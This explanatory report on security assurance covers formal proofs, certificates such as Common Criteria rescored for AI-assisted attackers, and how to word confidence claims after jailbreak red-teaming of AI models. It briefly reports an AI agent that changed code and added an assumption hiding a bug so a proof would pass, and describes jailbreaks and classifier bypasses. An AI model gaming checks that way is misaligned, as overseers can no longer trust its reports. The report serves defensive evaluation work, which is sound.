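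AI also makes it easier to keep a proof up to date. Adding one feature to seL4 changed less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6, an AI agent repaired the proofs within several hours, though most of their changes were small.

A proof about a design does not help if the code departs from the design. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, proved in 2025 that any transaction its design accepted could pay its fees. The programmers then made a mistake in the code, and a test machine crashed on a transaction that could not pay its fees. In later trials, Claude Opus 4.8 could not find the bug from the code and the design document, but it found the bug when the company gave it a formal specification of the faulty function and asked for a counterexample.

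### Checking what the proof takes for granted

A computer checks the 1.6 million lines of proof for the xv6 kernel, so nobody has to read them. But people still have to decide whether the theorem means what they intend. Its statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and a processor model of 21,212 lines, which together are almost four times as long as the kernel's code. The comparison is a little unfair, because other projects use the same processor model and help find its mistakes.

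These definitions can be wrong in ways that a checker cannot detect. Near the end of the xv6 project, an agent reported that the theorem about surviving power failures was empty because it assumed that the machine restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, which left nothing to recover. The agent had recorded this earlier in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. Another agent, unable to prove one function correct, changed the code and added an assumption that hid a bug.

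A mistake that makes the hardware look worse than it is gets noticed more easily than one that makes it look better, because the proof gets stuck and someone investigates. The first machine model for SafeJIT made the hardware look better in two ways. It left out the instruction cache, which on some processors can make a program run old code after it has written new code, and it assumed that the operating system would never use high memory addresses. Both omissions hid real bugs in the engine, so the agents were able to prove it safe despite them.

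Ebner found the omissions by asking an agent based on a different AI model to attack the assumptions, which took minutes. Once he corrected the omissions, the proofs failed at the faulty code. The test succeeded, but a review that found nothing would have had the same weakness as the three testers' report on the login server. The assurance gap therefore remains, but it now covers a few thousand lines of definitions and a description of the machine instead of the whole program.

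The proof checker is also software, so it can have bugs too. According to the newsletter Computer Things, these are much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. But most experience with checkers comes from people who wanted their proofs to be right. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two flaws that could make its core accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin had found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). The other came to light after Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

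That second flaw could be exploited even against the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted people. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this flaw. But according to Lean, Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw, showed how a single proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Using several checkers still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a flaw in each.

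Owners can also accept a weaker check without noticing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short false proof that relied on an optional shortcut. The shortcut depends on Lean's compiler as well as its core, and the two gave different results for one operation on text. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included the shortcut, but users had to check the list to see it.

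If developers train an AI system to write proofs that a checker accepts, the checker becomes a defense that the system may learn to defeat. An owner who fears a very capable system therefore needs to be more confident in the checker than mathematicians have usually had to be.

### Certificates for AI models

No specification defines which pictures show a cat, so nobody can prove that a large neural network classifies every picture correctly. Researchers can prove the narrower claim that no change below a certain size to a given picture will alter the model's answer. This guarantee, called certified robustness, covers every attack within that limit, including attacks that nobody has invented.

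The most flexible method is randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. A small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified distance as

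r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share of the votes, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, r is about 0.64. Because the shares are estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

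The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. A color picture 224 pixels on each side has 150,528 brightness values. Changing every value by one step out of 255 would be invisible but would move the picture by 1.52, more than twice the certified distance.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. The certificate applies to the picture the model receives, and if an attacker has already altered that picture, the certificate can guarantee that the model will keep giving the wrong answer. A model that called everything a cat would get a certificate for every picture. Standard certificates also don't cover rotated images, stolen models or hidden behavior planted during training. If attackers can see the certificates, they can use them to avoid searching where no attack exists.

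The guarantee still holds despite these objections. If a company knows that an attacker can change a picture only slightly, and that the model's original answer was right, it can rely on the guarantee against any attacker, but companies rarely know either of these things. A limit on the size of the change is even harder to justify for a chatbot, because a jailbreak may share hardly any words with the plain request it disguises.

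### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending proofs to an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which people or computers can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

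Suppose the company lets an AI system administer its login server and runs a command only if the system can prove that the command will not reveal a password. Even if the world model describes every file and program on the server correctly, it might treat email as harmless. The system could then email an employee and persuade her to send the password file. To rule that out, someone would have to model how people respond to persuasion.

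Andrew Dickson made a broader version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that nobody has models detailed and accurate enough to support strong proofs about things like human bodies and societies. Supporters can reply that AI systems may help build better models, as they have helped write proofs. But nothing can confirm that a model of society is complete in the way that a checker can confirm each step of a proof.

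Some people who work on formal methods have narrowed their goal. A newsletter once named after guaranteed safe AI is now called Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? (2025). Its author still likes the 2024 proposal but calls it "very scifi", and thinks the word "guarantee" obscures the need for several imperfect layers of defense. His main worries are that proofs do not rule out side-channel attacks such as Spectre, and that people may fail to specify what they actually want.

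His alternative is to verify the software that confines an AI system. seL4 suggests that people can write a specification for such software, because the software only has to control which data a program may read, change or send. The confined system could still look for physical effects that the proof leaves out, and to be useful, it must be able to send answers to people.

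## Certificates that name the attacker they cover

A company that buys its login server can rarely get a proof that the server meets a specification, but it may be able to get a certificate. A laboratory examines the product, and a certification body, often a government agency, approves the result. Some certificates state how strong an attacker the product should resist, so a buyer can see that the claim doesn't cover stronger ones. Threat-led tests of banks also start from particular attackers, but they have no common scale for comparing attackers.

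### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as operating systems, firewalls and smartcards. The product's developer writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should counter and the conditions in which people will use it. A protection profile is a reusable version of this document for a whole type of product. Evaluators check the product against the security target and then look for flaws.

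How hard they look depends on the vulnerability assessment level, which runs from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. According to ICCC's *AVA_VAN in Practice* (2026), a workshop description from the annual Common Criteria conference, the top three levels require evaluators to search public sources, analyze the product with progressively more of its design and code, and attack it. (The better-known levels EAL1 to EAL7 combine this work with requirements for documents, design and testing. EAL4, for example, includes AVA_VAN.3.)

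The standard measures an attacker's strength as attack potential. Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points, using this table from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022):

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; then 3 more for each extra month up to four months (13) and 2 more for each of the next two (17); anything longer 19 |
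| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. An easy window means less than a day of access to the product, and a moderate one means less than a month. Bespoke equipment is specially made, very expensive, or so specialized that somebody controls who can have it. The total determines which certificates the attack would invalidate:

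| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

A product can therefore hold a certificate at the highest level and still have known flaws, as long as every known way of exploiting them scores at least 25.

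The methodology gives an example of a very weak defense. Users of a shared terminal choose passcodes of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no sequences such as 3456. That leaves 5,026 four-digit codes. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets every five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour and will need about 42 hours on average to find a four-digit code. A layman could do this with no equipment and no inside knowledge, so the attack scores almost nothing.

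Common Criteria describes the point values as "not mathematically proven", and evaluators can adjust them for particular technologies. Several flaws that are each rated hard to exploit may also allow an easier attack when combined.

Evaluators can score only the attacks they know about. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate is meant to cover every attack that scores below 25, but the evidence for it is that a laboratory's staff looked for such attacks and found none that worked. Those attacks include six months of work by a lone expert with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access, which scores 23. Evaluators who spend less time than that have to judge what the expert would find in the remaining months.

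### Rescoring an attack with an AI system

Suppose the company buys a login server certified at AVA_VAN.5. The evaluators found one way in, which would take experts in two different fields three months, using documents that the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement and a few weeks of access to the running server. Now suppose an AI model lets one proficient person carry out the same attack in a week. The table uses the official points for this invented case.

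| Factor | Human team | With an AI model on limited release | With an AI model anyone can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **18** | **11** |
| Attack potential needed | Beyond High | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| Highest level the server meets | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.2 |

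The server no longer meets its level, even though nobody has changed it. If the faster attack also needs less than a day of access, the total with a public model falls to 8 and the server fails at every level.

The equipment score depends on who can use the model. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organizations, the model fitted the definition of bespoke equipment because Anthropic controlled who could have it. An attack loses the seven points for bespoke equipment once somebody releases a similar model to everyone. In July, ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, expected models with public weights to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, and many companies keep a login server for much longer than that.

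Some evidence suggests that AI is lowering the expertise score. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made attack skills much more widely accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier study, also by RAND, people had struggled even with AI assistance, and the benefit was not statistically significant.

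AI helps attackers less with the other factors. For example, an attacker can't easily use it to get a month alone with a machine in a guarded building. An attack that needs difficult access and several kinds of bespoke equipment gets 19 points for those two factors, so it stays in the Moderate range even if AI reduces the time and expertise scores to zero. Products that rely on physical protection should therefore keep more of their rating than software that anyone can download and study.

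The table has no entry for skill beyond that of human experts. An attack that needs experts in several fields scores only two points more for expertise than one that needs a single expert. An attack that no group of people could devise, but that a widely available AI system could carry out in a day over the internet, would score at most 8 and count as Basic. That rating would be correct, since the attack would be easy for anyone with the AI system, but human evaluators would have to discover the attack before they could score it.

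The methodology allows for old scores going out of date. Evaluators of a product made from certified components can usually skip flaws that were public before the relevant component was evaluated, but they have to recheck a flaw if new technology has made it much easier to exploit. They do this only when somebody commissions a new evaluation.

### Other scales that name an attacker

IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems such as those in chemical plants, has four security levels. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 adds sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 adds extended resources and high motivation.

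The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 has three assurance levels. Basic covers known basic risks, substantial covers attackers with limited skills and resources, and high covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, uses only the upper two, counting AVA_VAN.1 and 2 as substantial and AVA_VAN.3 to 5 as high. A product can therefore be "high" in the EU after an evaluation against Enhanced-Basic attackers, two steps below "High" in Common Criteria. A buyer who sees only the label could badly overestimate the attackers it was tested against.

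RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues (2024), proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting a model's weights from theft. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for an easy target, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 the ordinary operations of leading state agencies. SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The researchers imagined an SL5 attack as about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's existing infrastructure.

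| Scale | Top level | Strongest attacker included | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | AVA_VAN.5 | Any attack scoring up to 24 points | Attacks scoring 25 or more, and weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms |
| IEC 62443 | Level 4 | Highly motivated specialists with extended resources | No stated upper limit |
| EU Cybersecurity Act | High | People with significant skills and resources who use state-of-the-art attacks | Attacks ahead of the state of the art |
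| RAND | SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Anyone stronger, and a model that tries to copy out its own weights |

A scale with numbers makes it easier to see when an attacker falls outside it. An AI system that can do more in a week than 1,000 experts can do in years is plainly beyond SL5. IEC 62443 level 4 covers attackers with "extended resources", and a vendor could argue that this includes such a system, although the people who wrote the level's requirements had human attackers in mind. IEC 62443 also assigns levels largely by a system's protective features, so a system can reach level 4 without anyone having tested it with extended resources.

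All four scales are still more exact than most test reports. RedTeam Pentesting stated that a product was "secure" as tested but named no attacker, so readers could not tell whether the attackers they feared were stronger than the one the test covered.

### Windows 2000 and its protection profile

Stating a certificate's limits helps only if buyers read them. In October 2002 Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, then one of the highest levels for a general-purpose operating system. The evaluators had used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the NSA published in 1999. The profile assumes that users are well managed and not hostile, and it offers protection against accidental or casual attempts to break in. It is explicitly not meant for determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. It also assumes that any other system connected to the product is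 under the same management, so it does not cover connections to most of the internet.

Microsoft promoted the certificate as evidence of Windows 2000's security in realistic conditions. Since July 2002, a US policy had required evaluated products for national security systems, so government buyers had a strong reason to check for a certificate and less reason to read the profile behind it. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the evaluation gave good evidence that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. In his view, EAL4 described how carefully the evaluators had checked the product, and buyers also needed to know which requirements it had been checked against.

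Ten months after the certification, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The profile's assumptions excluded attacks from strangers' computers, so the worm did not contradict it. But a company that chose Windows 2000 for its login server because of the certificate would have learned very little from it about the risk of such an attack. There is little data on how many buyers made this mistake.

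### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Certificates can also mislead careful readers. In 2017 researchers, including a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, published ROCA, a flaw in how a library that the chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips generated RSA keys. To save time, the library built each key's two secret primes with a particular structure, which made them much easier to recover from the public key.

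Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* cites the researchers' estimate that breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 50 processor-years on average, or a month on 600 processors. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' account, reports that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices with Common Criteria certificates at EAL5 or higher, so it was at least five years old. It is unclear how many evaluations missed it.

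For an attacker who starts from the published method, the attack on a 2,048-bit key might score about 11: four points for a month, three for a proficient user and four for the processors. That score would normally fail a product at AVA_VAN.3 or above. But *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a commentary from the security company RSA, argues that the evaluations never covered the security of the fast method for generating primes. Evaluators checked whether the chip carried out its functions securely and assumed the functions themselves were secure. Under the 2022 methodology, evaluators must still leave out attacks that depend on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm, so a chip's certificate may be correct even though its keys are weak.

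EUCLEAK, by contrast, was the kind of flaw that evaluators were supposed to find. It affected the YubiKey 5, a small device that companies give employees as a second proof of identity at login. The device signs a challenge from the login server with a secret key. For each signature, its Infineon chip picks a new random number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the secret key. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed that one step of the calculation took slightly more or less time depending on the random number. The attack works as follows:

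1. The attacker steals an employee's password, for example with a fake login page.
2. She borrows the employee's YubiKey, opens its case and holds a probe near the chip.
3. She has the device sign challenges for a few minutes while she records its electromagnetic signals.
4. She returns the device and spends about a day calculating the secret key from the recordings.
5. She can now log in as the employee without the device.

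The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey measurements, Roche used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough.

The flaw had existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the affected chips and library passed about 80 evaluations, all at AVA_VAN.4 or 5. With an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw in each evaluation, there would have been only a 1.7% chance that all 80 missed it. But the evaluations were far from independent, since they covered just 19 chip models. Researchers in the field had thought this method of calculation was safe, and Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on it. Evaluators who shared that belief had little reason to look there, so later clean results added hardly any evidence to the first few.

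Unlike the laboratories, Roche could not read the library's source code, so he worked out how it operated using a cheap programmable card with a similar chip. His advantage was that he persisted with a question others regarded as settled. The project lasted two years, with long breaks, and he gave it up once before finishing.

Those breaks make it hard to say whether the attack contradicts an AVA_VAN.5 certificate. On the general scale, the attack gets six points for an expert, one for easy access and four for specialized equipment, plus the points for time. If Roche's working time was four months or less, the total is at most 24 and the chip fails. If it was longer, the total is at least 26 and the chip passes.

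Evaluators of such chips use a different scale, designed for smartcards, which gives one score for finding an attack and another for repeating it. According to O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, this scale gives at most six points for the time spent finding an attack, compared with 19 on the general scale. This is sensible, because one person's years of research can produce a method that others repeat in minutes. An AI model that finds an attack once and then supplies it to thousands of users would also let them repeat it quickly.

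Infineon has developed a repair, but most chips already in use can't receive it. Roche still recommends an affected YubiKey over no device, because the key protects against fake login pages and his attack requires physical access to it.

### Revisions in response to AI

Common Criteria is moving to its 2022 version, a change that has little to do with AI. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), certification bodies stopped accepting most new evaluations under the previous version in June 2024, with exceptions that last until the end of 2026 or 2027. The 2022 scoring table predates AI models that can carry out a whole attack.

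Some people who apply the tables have started to reconsider them. At GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and devices, O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts that is working on a rating method for software attacks. His slides from May 2026 list AI agents as a "new topic" under the time factor. He also complains that evaluators use the smartcard scale for products it was never meant for. That scale concentrates on physical attacks, although remote attacks matter more for connected devices.

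His example is an attack on the protected part of a phone's processor that combined four flaws. Each flaw alone would get only six to eight points for the effort of finding it, and the existing method does not really account for attacks that combine several flaws. This is a problem because AI models are getting better at combining them.

The program for the autumn 2026 Common Criteria conference included a panel on how AI affects evaluation, and ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation* lists the calculation of attack potential among the panel's planned subjects. ENISA has also updated its scoring guides, but its *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) still uses the factors of time, expertise, knowledge, access, equipment and opportunity.

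EU policy has moved further on AI in general than on scoring. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act to replace the 2019 one, and named AI among the technologies that are changing how attackers work (European Commission, 2026). In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, the Commission recognizes that AI lowers the expertise, time and resources an attacker needs, which are three of the factors that attack potential measures. The plan's first six actions concern matters such as testing AI models, access to them and faster repairs, but none calls for rescoring certified products.

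Faster repairs also create a problem, because a certificate applies to a particular version of a product. ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026) warns that attackers now use AI to compare a repaired program with the old one in minutes, which can reveal new flaws. Owners must either remain exposed while evaluators review the repair or immediately install a version that no evaluator has examined. Infineon had a working repair when Roche published EUCLEAK, but as far as he knew, it had not yet passed an evaluation.

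## What confidence claims the evidence supports

Anyone who writes a test report can name the attacker that the result covers, as some certificates do. Suppose the three testers fail to break into the login server. "The server is secure" goes far beyond what they showed. The company can write a claim no stronger than its evidence by filling in eight parts:

| Part of the claim | Example for the login server |
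|---|---|
| Target | Version 4.2, with its May 2026 settings |
| Testers and tools | Three penetration testers with public scanning tools and no AI model |
| Access | No account and no source code |
| Effort | 240 hours over two weeks |
| Attacks tried | Malformed input, password guessing and known flaws, but no phishing |
| Result | Nobody got in. In a positive control, the same team found nine flaws out of ten |
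| Attacker covered | People with similar skill, tools, access and time who use the same kinds of attack |
| Expiry | Any change to the server, a new kind of attack, a stronger tester, or six months |

The positive control matters even when the attackers are just like the testers. Without it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the server only a 50% chance of surviving another 240 hours of the same attack. The control lets the company say that the failed attack cut the odds of a flaw like the one in the control to about a tenth of what they were.

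Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a confidence claim that leaves out any of the test conditions or the type of harm tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's results depend on who is on it, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and whether the model can use tools. In the simulations in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), changing the written instructions for an automated red team changed both the attacks it generated and the harms it found. Results can also vary with the type of harm. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, says the team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Someone who heard only the first figure would overestimate the model's defenses against those other requests.

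Some developers already describe testers' access well. OpenAI reported that the access it gave the UK AI Security Institute to test its biological safeguards included prototypes of the safeguards, model versions without certain guardrails, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor for misuse.

The result also needs a definition of failure. Anthropic was disputing a reported jailbreak within days of releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to SecurityWeek. In July, Anthropic proposed a five-level severity scale that scores jailbreaks on how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find.

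### Kaur's table of permitted claims

Kaur has worked out how many independent prompts a developer needs to support different claims about an AI model that gives no harmful answers in testing. The number depends on the harm rate the developer wants to rule out, as the table shows. The claims about odds compare that rate with a rate half as high.

| Claim after a clean run | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
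|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of this harm rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A developer can also state a 95% upper limit on the harm rate after any number of prompts, though a short test gives a very loose limit. The largest benchmark Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A clean run on it supports every claim in the first column, but only the weakest claim in the second and none in the other two. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum, which is too few for any claim in the last column.

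A run with no harmful outputs on AdvBench's 520 prompts seems to be enough to cut the odds of a 1% harm rate to a tenth of what they were. But if the prompts give only as much evidence as 153 independent ones, as in the earlier example of prompts that share templates, the run only halves those odds. A clean run on AdvBench supports an upper limit of one in 174 on the harm rate, which is too high to show that the rate is as low as one in 10,000. Kaur wants developers to publish that limit instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful outputs.

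Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer should publicly register the types of harm it will test for, the rates it aims to detect, how it will choose prompts, and how the results will affect the decision. This stops it from choosing a convenient standard afterwards. Kaur also provides a template with 22 entries, which the developer should complete for each type of harm before using a clean result in an argument for safety. The entries include:

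- the threat model and the method of attack
- what counts as one trial, and the exact numbers of trials and harmful answers
- how strongly the answers to related prompts correlate
- how often the method succeeds against unsafe and safe models, and which positive control the developer used
- the likelihood ratio, and the ratio the developer needed
- how well attacks from families outside the main test succeed
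- the strongest claim in the table that the figures allow

A harm rate depends on whether each prompt or each response counts as a trial. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response would be more useful because users receive individual responses. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact figures for both the harmful cases and the total.

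Developers should already have most of the information the template requires, but the success rate against safe models is hard to measure. The template also has no entry for an expiry date or for the share of flaws the testers can't find. The success rate for unfamiliar families of attack comes closest to measuring that share, but somebody must already know those families to test them.

### Safety cases and defeaters

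A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case whose main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it: that the system would not help people carry out conventional cyberattacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Because developers have blind spots about their own systems, Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to look for defeaters, which are recorded reasons why the argument might fail. The developer then has to refute each defeater or change the system or the argument.

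A safety case for the login server might run as follows:

1. The testers can find nearly all flaws of certain kinds.
2. They looked for such flaws and found none.
3. So the server probably has no flaws of those kinds.
4. No attacker will be able to use flaws of any other kind.
5. So attackers probably won't break in.

The possibility that a stronger attacker exists is a reason to doubt step 4. Another month of testing with the same testers would strengthen the first three steps but not step 4.

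The company could limit step 5 to attackers like the testers. It could hire a stronger tester, which would leave only attackers stronger than that one unaccounted for. It could replace step 4 with something that does not depend on the attacker's skill, such as a proof or a limit on password guesses, though it would then need to defend the assumptions behind these. Or it could accept that someone may get in, but argue that the damage would be small because the server holds no payroll data and staff can shut it down within minutes.

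Putting numbers on such an argument is difficult. The fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined had only seven parts, but 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part. If a company has that much confidence in six parts but only 70% confidence that no stronger attacker will appear, its confidence in the whole fragment is 67%. Even certainty about the other six parts would raise it only to 70%.

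The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that all of them must be true. Several different arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 4%. But one very capable attacker might defeat both, in which case the arguments are not independent.

Barrett and colleagues also tried using AI models instead of an expert panel to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate. The models could all make the same mistake, like the eight AI code reviewers that all missed the same 23 flaws.

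Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in numbered claims about the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. It mostly states likelihoods in words, such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which an attack that nobody had imagined would undermine. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale. Either would make the model a stronger attacker than the one Anthropic assessed.

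### Three published claims, rewritten

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) describes classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic expected the classifiers to "hold up for several days" while leading red-team experts attacked them nonstop. This statement is better than most because Anthropic specified an attacker and a period, but it didn't define "hold up".

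The evidence in the card is mixed. Within a few hours, testers from the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

In a public bug bounty, people spent roughly 1,000 hours and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. They were attacking Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and they could neither automate their attacks through the API nor go back a step after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back, and got Fable 5 to complete 5% of its tasks, but it used the older model Opus 4.7. A claim that fits this evidence would be:

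In June 2026, expert testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyberattacks within hours. Within about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. No tester found a universal jailbreak. These results apply to skilled teams working for days with the tools of mid-2026. They provide little evidence about teams that work for months or have stronger AI attackers.

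**GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI describes this model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier tests and ran new attacks with its latest automated attackers, alongside other internal and external testing. Success against old jailbreaks mainly shows that the repairs worked. If OpenAI ran the same attacks on both models, it could write:

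> GPT-6 Astra resisted known jailbreaks and our current testers' attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, at the following rates. We do not know whether the same is true for attackers who use other methods.

A correct comparison with an older model can still give a buyer little information about any particular attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) also makes a comparison, describing the model's safeguards as the company's strongest set. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the UK institute's red team had got hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

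The amount of effort put into a test doesn't show how likely the test was to find a flaw. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. To judge that search, readers would also need the result of a positive control, such as running the same search on a model known to have a universal jailbreak.

**The UK government's 40-fold improvement.** The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement, reported that every system the institute had tested was still open to some form of bypass. This needs almost no rewriting, because it reports successful attacks. The announcement also described a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in the time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, from minutes to several hours. That figure depends on the testers, so a more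 exact version would be:

> Our red team found a universal jailbreak in both an older and a newer model, but took about 40 times as long on the newer one. Attackers using other methods may find a larger or smaller difference.

### When claims expire

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. The failure of earlier attack programs was no longer enough evidence to claim that one of those systems would resist automated attacks. The technique did not affect claims about attackers who write prompts by hand, but fewer attackers would now be limited to that method.

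The same distinction applies if an AI model much better than the three testers becomes available to attack the login server:

| Earlier claim | After the stronger tester appears |
|---|---|
| Three testers failed to get in during May | Still true |
| Attackers like those testers would probably fail | Still supported if the server is unchanged, but describes fewer attackers |
| Attackers in general would probably fail | Lapses until the new tester has tried |
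| User names cannot overflow their 64 bytes | Still proved, unless someone finds an error in the proof or its assumptions |
| A trillion guesses have a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a random 50-bit password | Still true, but the attacker may find a way around the limit on guesses |

A defense's owner can renew a lapsed claim by testing the defense against the new attack. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying Boundary Point Jailbreaking to safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic reported that the firm found no universal jailbreak but had some success with single questions. The renewed claim covers only the technique as one firm used it for about five days, and a team with more time or experience might do better.

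A confidence claim can also stop holding when the target changes. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from the same day, still reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and predicted that someone eventually would. The Amazon finding was narrower, as the researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same.

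Anthropic trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, and attackers can use others. The post also reports that US government testers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but that description doesn't specify which attackers the safeguards can stop.

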